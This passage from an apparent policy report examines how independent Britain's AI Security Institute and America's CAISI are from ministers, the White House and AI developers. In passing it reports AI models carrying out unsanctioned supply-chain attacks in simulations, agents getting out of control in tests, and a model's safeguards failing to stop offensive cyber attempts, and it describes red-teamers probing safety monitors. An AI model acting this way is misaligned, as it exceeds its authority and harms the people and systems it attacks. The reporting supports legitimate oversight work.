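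Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon, and both AISI and his office put it online. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a small group of ministers who can settle a question on behalf of the whole government, so it can resolve disputes between departments that a junior minister could not. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, found that such a committee worked for cyber security when a senior minister led it, and the prime minister is the most senior minister. But a prime minister has little time, so the committee could rarely meet.

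The committee gives Britain one of the usual signs of a policy field, a group of ministers who answer for the subject, but it covers AI in general rather than AI security specifically. The Prime Minister's Office described its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and did not say whether AISI's directors would attend. Without a seat or a right to submit papers, they would depend on ministers to raise their findings.

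Burnham used the occasion to set out what he wants from Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He hopes for a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers report risks and incidents promptly
- independent experts check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors

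AISI is to publish details of international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham (2026) followed up in writing with the MPs on the Liaison Committee in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

So much happened within a day that officials must have prepared at least some of these plans before the letter. The letter probably mattered more as a public justification than as their origin, though it may also have persuaded Burnham to go further or faster than he had intended.

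### Publishing with the prime minister's permission

A prime minister can ask for a letter to be published or can withhold it. Publication on 30 November shows that AISI's directors were willing to give Burnham bad news and that he was willing to share it. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if he disagreed with them, because he wanted other countries to accept new rules and a warning from his own scientists strengthened his case.

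Outsiders also don't know how many letters the directors have sent. If the directors had written a similar one in March and a minister had ignored it, the public could not have known. AISI's staff could not have released it themselves, because civil servants need authority to disclose official information.

AISI's other publications are better evidence that it is free in practice. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people then install. AISI also published an incident report on agents that got out of control during one of its own tests. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament about that incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic.

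Staff at a captured or timid institute would have been tempted to leave out both findings. But the reports embarrassed a company and AISI itself, and neither contradicted a minister. In October Narayan used AISI's work to support his own announcements. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release the Cabinet Office issued jointly with AISI, he confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. In his speech that day he said it would shortly publish its views on technical standards. AISI is part of the government, so this is not improper, but it makes scientific results harder for readers to separate from political messages.

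A harder case would be a report that a government AI service was unsafe, or that a policy Burnham had promoted was failing. AISI does not appear to have published such a report, either because no such case has come up or because it has been kept private.

### Jade Leung's two roles and the choice of leaders

At the end of September 2026, Jade Leung stepped back for personal reasons from her two full-time jobs, as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she then became the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

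Leung is security adviser to a taskforce whose main aims are growth and wider use of AI. She is also vice-chair of the institute that would have to report any danger in the models the taskforce wants to use. Suppose the taskforce planned to put an AI agent in charge of benefit claims, and AISI's testers thought the agent too easy to manipulate. Leung might have advised on the plan before she saw the test results. That would be awkward even if she acted in good faith, because people are slow to see faults in a project they have helped to design.

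Her earlier work mixed the two kinds of task closely. Narayan praised her both for building AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages data centres. The new arrangement separates her roles more clearly in some ways, because she no longer runs AISI's technical work while advising the prime minister full-time, and her taskforce job is specifically about security.

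There is also a good case for the overlap. A tester who understands what ministers are about to decide can examine the right problem in time, and an adviser who knows the test results can explain how uncertain they are. In many governments, scientists and policy officials barely meet. The government could keep the benefits of the overlap and reduce the conflict by publishing which decisions the vice-chair may make, and by keeping Leung out of AISI's reports on systems she has advised the taskforce to adopt. The September announcement gives neither the length of her term nor the grounds on which ministers could remove her.

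AISI's directors have changed often. Oliver Ilott was director when AISI reviewed its first year (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and by November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell were running the institute. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used turnover of agency heads to measure independence, and AISI would score badly on that measure. But three sets of directors in about two years is a very small sample, and people leave young organisations for many reasons. No published evidence suggests that a minister forced anyone out.

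De Zoete advised Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, and now helps to lead AISI under a Labour government. That counts against the idea that the post rewards party loyalty. It also shows that Britain draws its AI advisers and the people who run its testing institute from the same small circle. An open appointment with a fixed term, after a hearing before MPs, would not widen that circle much, but would make it harder to remove a director over an unwelcome report.

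### Putting AISI on a statutory footing

In November 2024 Kyle said he would make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, so that it could act fully in the public's interest. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, says the government made a similar promise in its response to the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan. By December 2026 ministers had not passed a law to make the change.

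ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator with the power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. Its proposal would place the regulator under DSIT, so the new body would now need a different host. The proposal would both protect AISI's findings from ministers and give AISI power over companies, but Parliament could make either change without the other. A regulator that answered to a minister could have great power over developers and still be unable to publish criticism of the government.

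The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. On that view, AISI should not make the final decision on a dangerous model, but it is still reasonable to protect its measurements, because voters can only judge whether ministers took too much risk if they know what the testers told ministers.

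Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, argued that expertise matters as well as legislation. He recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833. The comparison also supports a law, because an act of Parliament created those inspectors and let them enter the mills. AISI has many more experts but no such right of access to AI developers.

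British law already has suitable models. The government created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after critics blamed the agriculture ministry for putting farmers' interests before consumers' safety during the mad cow disease crisis. The Climate Change Committee, set up under a 2008 act, gives advice that the government can reject but must answer. The first four tests of independence show how far AISI's position differs from theirs.

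| Body | Who can abolish it | Who sets its money | Who appoints its leaders | Who can stop it publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The prime minister | Its host department, within limits set by the Treasury | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers |
| Food Standards Agency | Parliament | The Treasury, with Parliament's approval | Ministers appoint the chair | No minister acting alone; the law lets it publish its advice to them |
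| Climate Change Committee | Parliament | The UK and devolved governments | UK and devolved ministers appoint the chair | No minister acting alone; it must report to Parliament every year |

Formally, AISI fails all four tests. The other two bodies do better mainly on abolition and publication, since politicians still choose their chairs and control their funding. A law modelled on those bodies would therefore leave ministers with a lot of influence over AISI, but ministers could no longer close the institute by written statement or keep its advice secret simply because they disliked it.

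A new law need not end the startup model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky science, has its own act and can set its staff's pay outside normal civil service rules. Ministers cannot dissolve it for its first ten years. The agency formally started nearly two years after its bill was introduced in March 2021, and AISI could keep working during a similar wait.

### Whether distance would cost influence

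The best argument against moving AISI away from ministers is that ministers listen to it now. Its directors wrote on a Sunday, and on Monday the prime minister read their conclusion to MPs. A separate agency might have spent weeks preparing a formal report and waited months for a formal reply, and AI changes quickly enough for such a delay to matter. Being part of the government may also help AISI work with intelligence agencies and get the attention of company bosses.

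The Cabinet Office makes a similar case for the AI Taskforce, citing the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as proof that a unit with a direct line to the prime minister can achieve a great deal. The comparison works for a team with something to deliver. The Vaccines Taskforce bought vaccines and needed ministers to approve large contracts fast, while the medicines regulator used its own legal powers to decide whether the vaccines were safe. AISI's job is closer to the regulator's, although AISI can't block a product, so the vaccine programme is better evidence for keeping safety assessment separate from delivery.

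Vallance's experience in the pandemic supports both sides of the argument. He co-chaired the highly influential committee of scientists that advised ministers. In the first months the government did not publish the committee's minutes or a full list of its members, so people could not tell whether ministers were following the scientific advice they kept citing. The government released both in May 2020 after heavy criticism, and the scientists kept their access to ministers.

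A body can be independent of government and still have influence. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, was set up by statute and has a protected chair. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. Investors, already worried about the cost, took the missing forecast as another bad sign and sold British government debt. The office had influence partly because people expected to hear from it. AISI has no fixed publication dates, so its silence would not cause the same alarm.

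Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another reason to loosen AISI's ties to the government. They think AISI can act as an honest broker between countries because neither AI superpower created it. That will be harder if other governments see its standards as part of Burnham's G20 campaign. A Chinese or American official might accept a British scientist's measurement but distrust one presented with the prime minister's slogan.

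AISI's influence seems to come mostly from its expertise and its regular contact with ministers, and a law could preserve both. Parliament could leave AISI in the Cabinet Office, give its director a fixed term and require the institute to publish its advice within, say, three months, with dangerous details removed. Ministers might then ask for less advice in writing, which would be a real drawback, but they can already do that today without the public finding out.

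## The United States: a testing centre under White House direction

CAISI has no statute of its own either. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and placed it in NIST, which could already do research and write voluntary standards under older laws. Congress had added AI to those duties in January 2021. If the commerce secretary closed CAISI, the duties would stay with NIST, but no law would oblige the agency to test frontier models.

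In 2024, committees in both the House and the Senate approved bills that would have established the institute in law. Neither bill got a floor vote, so the Trump administration inherited a body it could rename, redirect or close without asking Congress.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry." Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February, and the institute had no part in that month's AI summit in Paris. At the end of May, officials planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its duties largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Five days later,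 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." But he kept the centre in NIST, and it continued to test models. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

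Carson was mostly right about the testing, but the centre also took on promoting American AI. In March, a NIST presentation (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. The first two were spreading AI through the American economy and shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI. CAISI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If its staff disclosed a serious fault in an American model, they would give those governments a reason to regulate it.

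The spelling CAISSI comes from the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September. It tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technology. NIST updated its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after Trump signed the order.

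The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the new name in full, with "AI" now standing for "Advancing Innovation". It describes the centre's main role in the same sentence that NIST (2025) used after the first renaming, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". CAISSI is therefore the same body with the same job. Some NIST pages from before the order still use the old name.

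### What NIST can offer a testing body

NIST has done measurement work for American industry since 1901, but it can't fine a company or ban a product. It has a record of publishing unwelcome results. Companies voluntarily submit facial recognition software to NIST, which publishes each program's error rates under the developer's name. In 2019 it reported that many of these programs wrongly matched Asian and Black faces far more often than white ones.

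CAISI's arrangements with AI developers are less open. Under the agreements NIST described in March 2026, CAISI staff can test models before and after release, and the companies waive the terms of service that forbid breaking a model's safeguards. CAISI then shares the results in confidence to help improve those safeguards. AI developers have no reason to expect NIST to publish their scores, as it does for facial recognition companies.

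NIST is also far from the people who make decisions. When the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the decision formally belonged to the Commerce Department, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle involving the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former AI adviser to the president and several business leaders. CAISI played only a peripheral part, though its head reportedly received a briefing on Anthropic's technology. Transformer adds that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI reported any privately.

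NIST's neutrality has failed before under a stronger agency's influence. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a standard for generating random numbers, which NIST had adopted in 2006. NIST advised people to stop using it, and in 2014 outside reviewers recommended that NIST build its own cryptography expertise so that it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. CAISI has strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But it has few of them, and in June 2026 the NSA gained the leading role in testing models' hacking ability.

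### How the White House took control in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the dismissal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Chris Fall replaced him.

Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a Commerce Department official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the account is right, White House control began with the commerce secretary's consent, even though his department was losing influence. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

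Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of classified testing and requires them to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. But when the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", he must consult officials including Kratsios, Cairncross and the head of CISA, and doesn't have to consult anyone from Commerce or NIST.

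This reversed the arrangement in March, when CAISI still chaired TRAINS, the taskforce on AI and national security, and the NSA was a member of the taskforce. The order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, however, so CAISI could go on testing whether models help with biological or chemical weapons. The order also puts no limits on what CAISI publishes.

A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the testing unit because of growing national security concerns. Reports that month also said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

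Senator Ted Budd protested in a letter on 26 June (Budd 2026). He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied it to Lutnick, which suggests he thought the first two were in charge. He asked that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible", which leaves room to keep dangerous details secret. He took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share test results with researchers, but its text gives that decision to the three lead agencies together.

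The centre's leadership changed again during the dispute over publishing. Fall resigned in July after three months (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*), and Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, became acting head. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons for the leadership changes, the deleted agreements and the stop to publishing, and wanted answers by 1 September.

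According to Reuters, the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. By early November officials had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The AP describes CAISI as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but no law makes it independent.

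### What CAISI stopped publishing

The same article's claim that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes three assessments of Chinese models that came out after the reported ban. Two covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The third, a joint assessment with AISI, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

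NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment in July, so any complete stop lasted less than two months. Budd's letter may have helped, but no public evidence links it to the publication. CAISI published at least four assessments of Chinese models in 2026, including a May report on DeepSeek V4. That matches the number of test reports NIST promised for 2027 if Congress gave it no extra money.

CAISI also kept publishing guidance. In the autumn it advised developers on preparing for incidents during model training and testing. On 24 November it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan an attack.

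American models are missing from this output. The last report in NIST's list that is mainly about an American model covers a joint test with the British institute in late 2024, when Biden was president. The 2026 ban may have blocked reports that CAISI was about to publish. But no such report had appeared in the year and a half before the ban, so that gap has another cause, perhaps the confidential agreements with developers.

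CAISI's assessments of Chinese models may also have become narrower. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. CAISI did this for DeepSeek's models in 2025. Khanna, relying on press reports, says the latest assessments leave the subject out.

### The reasons for and against White House control

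The administration's main public reason for moving the officials was coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The order of 2 June similarly argues that advanced AI raises new national security concerns which agencies need to handle together. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also presents the order as part of a policy of removing burdensome rules.

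The coordination argument has some force, because CAISI's work seems to have had little effect on the decision about Mythos and Fable, and a team that reports to Kratsios might be heard sooner. The Associated Press notes that some people expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British government gives the same reason for placing AISI near the prime minister.

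Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Burns's dismissal supports her concern, because he was replaced in a technical post at least partly over a quarrel with his former employer. Khanna writes in his letter that reports suggest the White House also ousted Fall, but the other accounts say only that he resigned.

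Better coordination would justify moving officials, but it doesn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing. The risk that a detailed cyber report could help an attacker is a better reason, but CAISI and AISI published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability that same summer, so the administration evidently thought some cyber results were safe to release. The argument for secrecy is weaker still for tests of Chinese propaganda, because publishing them would not help an attacker. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

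The administration has also asked Congress for more money for CAISI and promised more published evaluations in return, which doesn't fit well with a settled plan to silence it. More likely, several officials wanted different things. The record doesn't show who gave the order to stop publishing or exactly what it covered.

### The bills that would put CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The initials would again be CAISI. In the draft of 16 June, the centre's duties closely resemble its present ones:

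- test American frontier models and those of foreign adversaries under voluntary agreements
- study weaknesses such as tampering, data leaks and tricks that defeat safeguards
- help write voluntary standards
- compare American and foreign progress in AI

It could run classified tests, while its present mission is to lead unclassified ones. It would have no power to regulate.

The hiring cap of 15 applies only to experts whom the commerce secretary could hire outside the usual civil service rules, on pay of up to the vice president's salary. The secretary could appoint as many ordinary staff as necessary. Fifteen well-paid researchers would be a real gain for a centre whose main problem is competing with company salaries, though a small one compared with AISI's technical staff of more than 100.

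Under the draft, the commerce secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST but does not have to. The study could consider transferring the centre to another agency within the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency there. It would not cover a move to the Department of Energy or the Department of War, which some lawmakers have considered.

Under the draft, CAISI could not publish information that a company had given it without the company's consent, and no government in the United States could use that information to regulate the company. This protection might encourage developers to share more. But the draft doesn't make clear whether the results of CAISI's own tests count as information "provided" by the developer whose model it tested. If they do, a company could block an embarrassing report by refusing consent.

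A rival plan, the Great American AI Act, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. Obernolte drafted it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The licences would fill a gap in the Illinois audit law. The plan would also make CAISI more like a regulator, and CAISI might lose the goodwill that developers show a neutral measurement agency.

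Neither plan was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call, and no later step is recorded. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act had not introduced it by July. Transformer reports that a clause overriding state AI laws had put off most Democrats and all but ended its chances in this Congress, although lawmakers might revive the section on CAISI after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

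### What a statute would have changed

Obernolte's bill would have prevented little of what happened to CAISI in 2026. The table applies the draft of 16 June to the year's events as if it had already been law.

| Event in 2026 | Relevant terms of the bill | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| April: White House removes Burns | Commerce secretary appoints the director; no fixed term or limit on dismissal | None |
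| May: Commerce deletes web pages on testing agreements | CAISI must have a process for agreements, but need not publish them | None |
| June: order gives other agencies the lead on frontier models | Director joins any AI policy process that the president's office convenes, and may advise the National Security Council directly | A voice in the process, without control of it |
| June: officials stop CAISI publishing evaluations | Director "may" publish evaluations and must publish guidelines | Weak protection for evaluations, better for guidelines |
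| July: Fall resigns and no permanent head follows | Secretary must appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law | None for later vacancies |
| September: CAISI becomes CAISSI | Congress sets the name | Protects the legal name only |
| October: plan to move three officials to the White House | Centre must be in NIST | Might stop a transfer of the whole centre, but probably not of a few staff |

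The seat in White House discussions would have mattered most. In June, CAISI's director could have argued, including in writing to the National Security Council, that the NSA lacks expertise in biology or that NIST should have a say in which models count as frontier models, though Trump could still have signed the same order. The bill would also have caused new confusion, because CAISI would define a "covered frontier system" while the NSA decided what was a "covered frontier model".

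The bill lets the director decide whether to publish evaluations. An official who told CAISI to withhold one would be overriding a decision that Congress had assigned to the director, and members of Congress could ask why. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time would probably comply.

Changing "may" to "must" would help, with an exception for details that could assist an attacker. The record of American climate reports suggests that a legal duty to publish makes it harder for a government to withhold a report without anyone noticing, though a determined government can still stop the work. A 1990 law requires the government to publish a national climate assessment at least every four years. In 2018 the first Trump administration published one that contradicted the president's views. In 2025 his second administration dismissed all the authors working on the next one.

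A fixed term for the director would have made it harder to remove Burns if Congress had also limited the grounds for dismissal. Such limits are legally uncertain. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not limit the president's grounds for dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator. The courts might allow more protection for a director of CAISI, who would rank much lower and have no regulatory powers. Obernolte's bill doesn't include any such protection.

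Even a name set by Congress offers limited protection. Only Congress can change the legal name of the Department of Defense, but since September 2025 the administration has called it the Department of War. Executive Order 14409 gives duties to the "Secretary of War", while Obernolte's bill refers to the "Secretary of Defense".

### CAISI and the first four tests of independence

The commerce secretary can abolish or redirect CAISI today, and the president can tell the secretary to do so. Obernolte's bill would require an act of Congress to abolish it, but the law would expire after five years. NIST could then keep the centre open with the same legal status it has now. The expiry date would force Congress to review CAISI's work, but it would also let the centre's opponents end its protection just by blocking a renewal.

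Congress sets most of CAISI's funding each year, and NIST decides how much of the permitted $10 million to spend. The executive branch controls the rest more directly. Transformer reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computer systems. The loan brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million and explains IFP's higher estimate. When it ends, CAISI could lose a third of that funding without a vote in Congress.

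The Commerce Department formally chooses the centre's head, but the White House overruled it on Burns within days. The present arrangement is even weaker because Raman, the acting head, also has to run NIST and, as its director, serves at the president's pleasure. He has little reason to start a dispute over one unpublished report.

CAISI fails the publication test in practice as well as on paper. British ministers could stop AISI from publishing too, but AISI still published unfavourable findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American model since Trump returned to office. It has published unfavourable results about Chinese companies, but the administration has no reason to protect them.

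## Independence from the companies whose models are tested

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to test developers' models, so both rely on voluntary agreements that a company can abandon at any time. In September 2026 the White House also interrupted AISI's access, even though the companies had been willing to give it.

### What the access agreements promise

In DSIT's published *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and information on what the models can do, how fast AI is advancing and which security risks are emerging. The memorandum lasts 36 months. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", so Google DeepMind could withhold its next model without breaking a law or a contract.

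The memorandum's wording is vague. "Priority" could mean a month before release or one day before, and "technical access" could mean use of a chat window or access to the model's internal workings. The memorandum does not cover draft reports or AISI's right to publish.

The UK government's agreement with Google DeepMind covers a lot besides testing. The company may lend engineers to government departments, will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and will try to build a version of its Gemini model around England's national curriculum. Both sides agree that signing gives the company no advantage in future contracts. Even so, a minister who wanted these services would have a reason to hope for a mild report from AISI the next time it assesses Gemini.

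The American agreements are less public. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum in August 2024 that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 CAISI had updated both and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the new agreements, developers may supply models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

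Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes access to more than their finished models in 2025. Anthropic let the testers try early versions of the filters that screen Claude's answers, and OpenAI showed AISI the reasoning of an automated monitor that looks for biological misuse. Testers who can see why a monitor missed a dangerous request find weaknesses much faster than outsiders who see only the answer. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to inform governments and help developers protect their systems. That help is probably a large part of why the companies cooperate.

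AISI keeps many of the results private. In February 2024 the technology trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute would not disclose its detailed results or methods. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, so it is sensible to keep the methods secret. Withholding the results mainly protects the developer, though it also gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it.

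No published term specifies whether developers see drafts of AISI's reports. Some review is useful because a company may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker, but review can turn into a requirement that the company approve the text. METR, a private testing group in California, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

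If a company refuses access, AISI can complain in public, or wait and test the released model with its safeguards on, as any customer could. It can also test open-weight models without a company's permission. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models would therefore give AISI a rough idea of a closed model's abilities, but months too late to affect the closed model's release.

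A developer may have a legitimate security reason to refuse outside testers access to its models. A report for the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) examined how secure such access is. It found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and agreements, with no common framework or even vocabulary, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Hackers working for a hostile state could exploit weaknesses in these arrangements. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer that turned a tester away was worried about theft or about bad results.

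### The access dispute of September and October 2026

The White House had been tightening its control over American models since the summer. In June the Commerce Department issued an export control order, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

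Trump's executive order of 2 June promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government. OpenAI's executives said later that month that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but had not released it. British officials therefore had no public rules to consult when the next dispute began.

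In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to a set of American organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

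On 22 September, Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

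An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners. This is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in common software could put American networks at risk, but it is a weaker reason for excluding a close ally's testing institute, which could help find the flaws. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release at the start of September. Either officials did not apply the policy to Astra, or American testers had already finished with it.

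Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly counts the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, and Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI's response is less clear, because it declined to comment to Bloomberg and the reports do not establish that it held back a model it would otherwise have shared.

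On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to its requests for comment. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, which suggests that the Telegraph's report was right, at least about OpenAI.

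Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer for Anthropic's models. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, officials must have given the instruction by early September, and AISI would have gone more than five weeks without early access to Anthropic's new models.

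Google DeepMind's promise of priority access would not have helped, because AISI could not enforce it, while the US government could threaten a company with export controls. AISI's access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the developers, and a report that angered the White House could reduce that access as much as one that angered OpenAI.

CAISI, by contrast, is part of a government that can block a company's exports, so a developer would take a risk by refusing CAISI. It has more trouble publishing what it finds.

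### Staff who have worked on both sides

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at a frontier developer. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly moved the other way, joining Anthropic after serving as the first director of the US institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give his earnings to charity.

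Staff who come from a company may trust their old colleagues too readily, and staff who hope to join one may avoid offending it. Research on other public bodies gives mixed evidence about the second danger. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left to defend companies had generally been tougher than their colleagues, which showed future employers how good they were.

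AI testers are probably more like the lawyers, because a researcher who quickly breaks a model's safeguards becomes a more attractive hire for the company that built them. Managers who decide whether to publish the result are closer to the examiners, because a company could reward them for keeping quiet. Rules on future jobs therefore matter most for senior staff.

Butcher reports that after leaving AISI, Irving told The Guardian that AI companies do not have the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. This criticism suggests that he is not simply loyal to his former employers.

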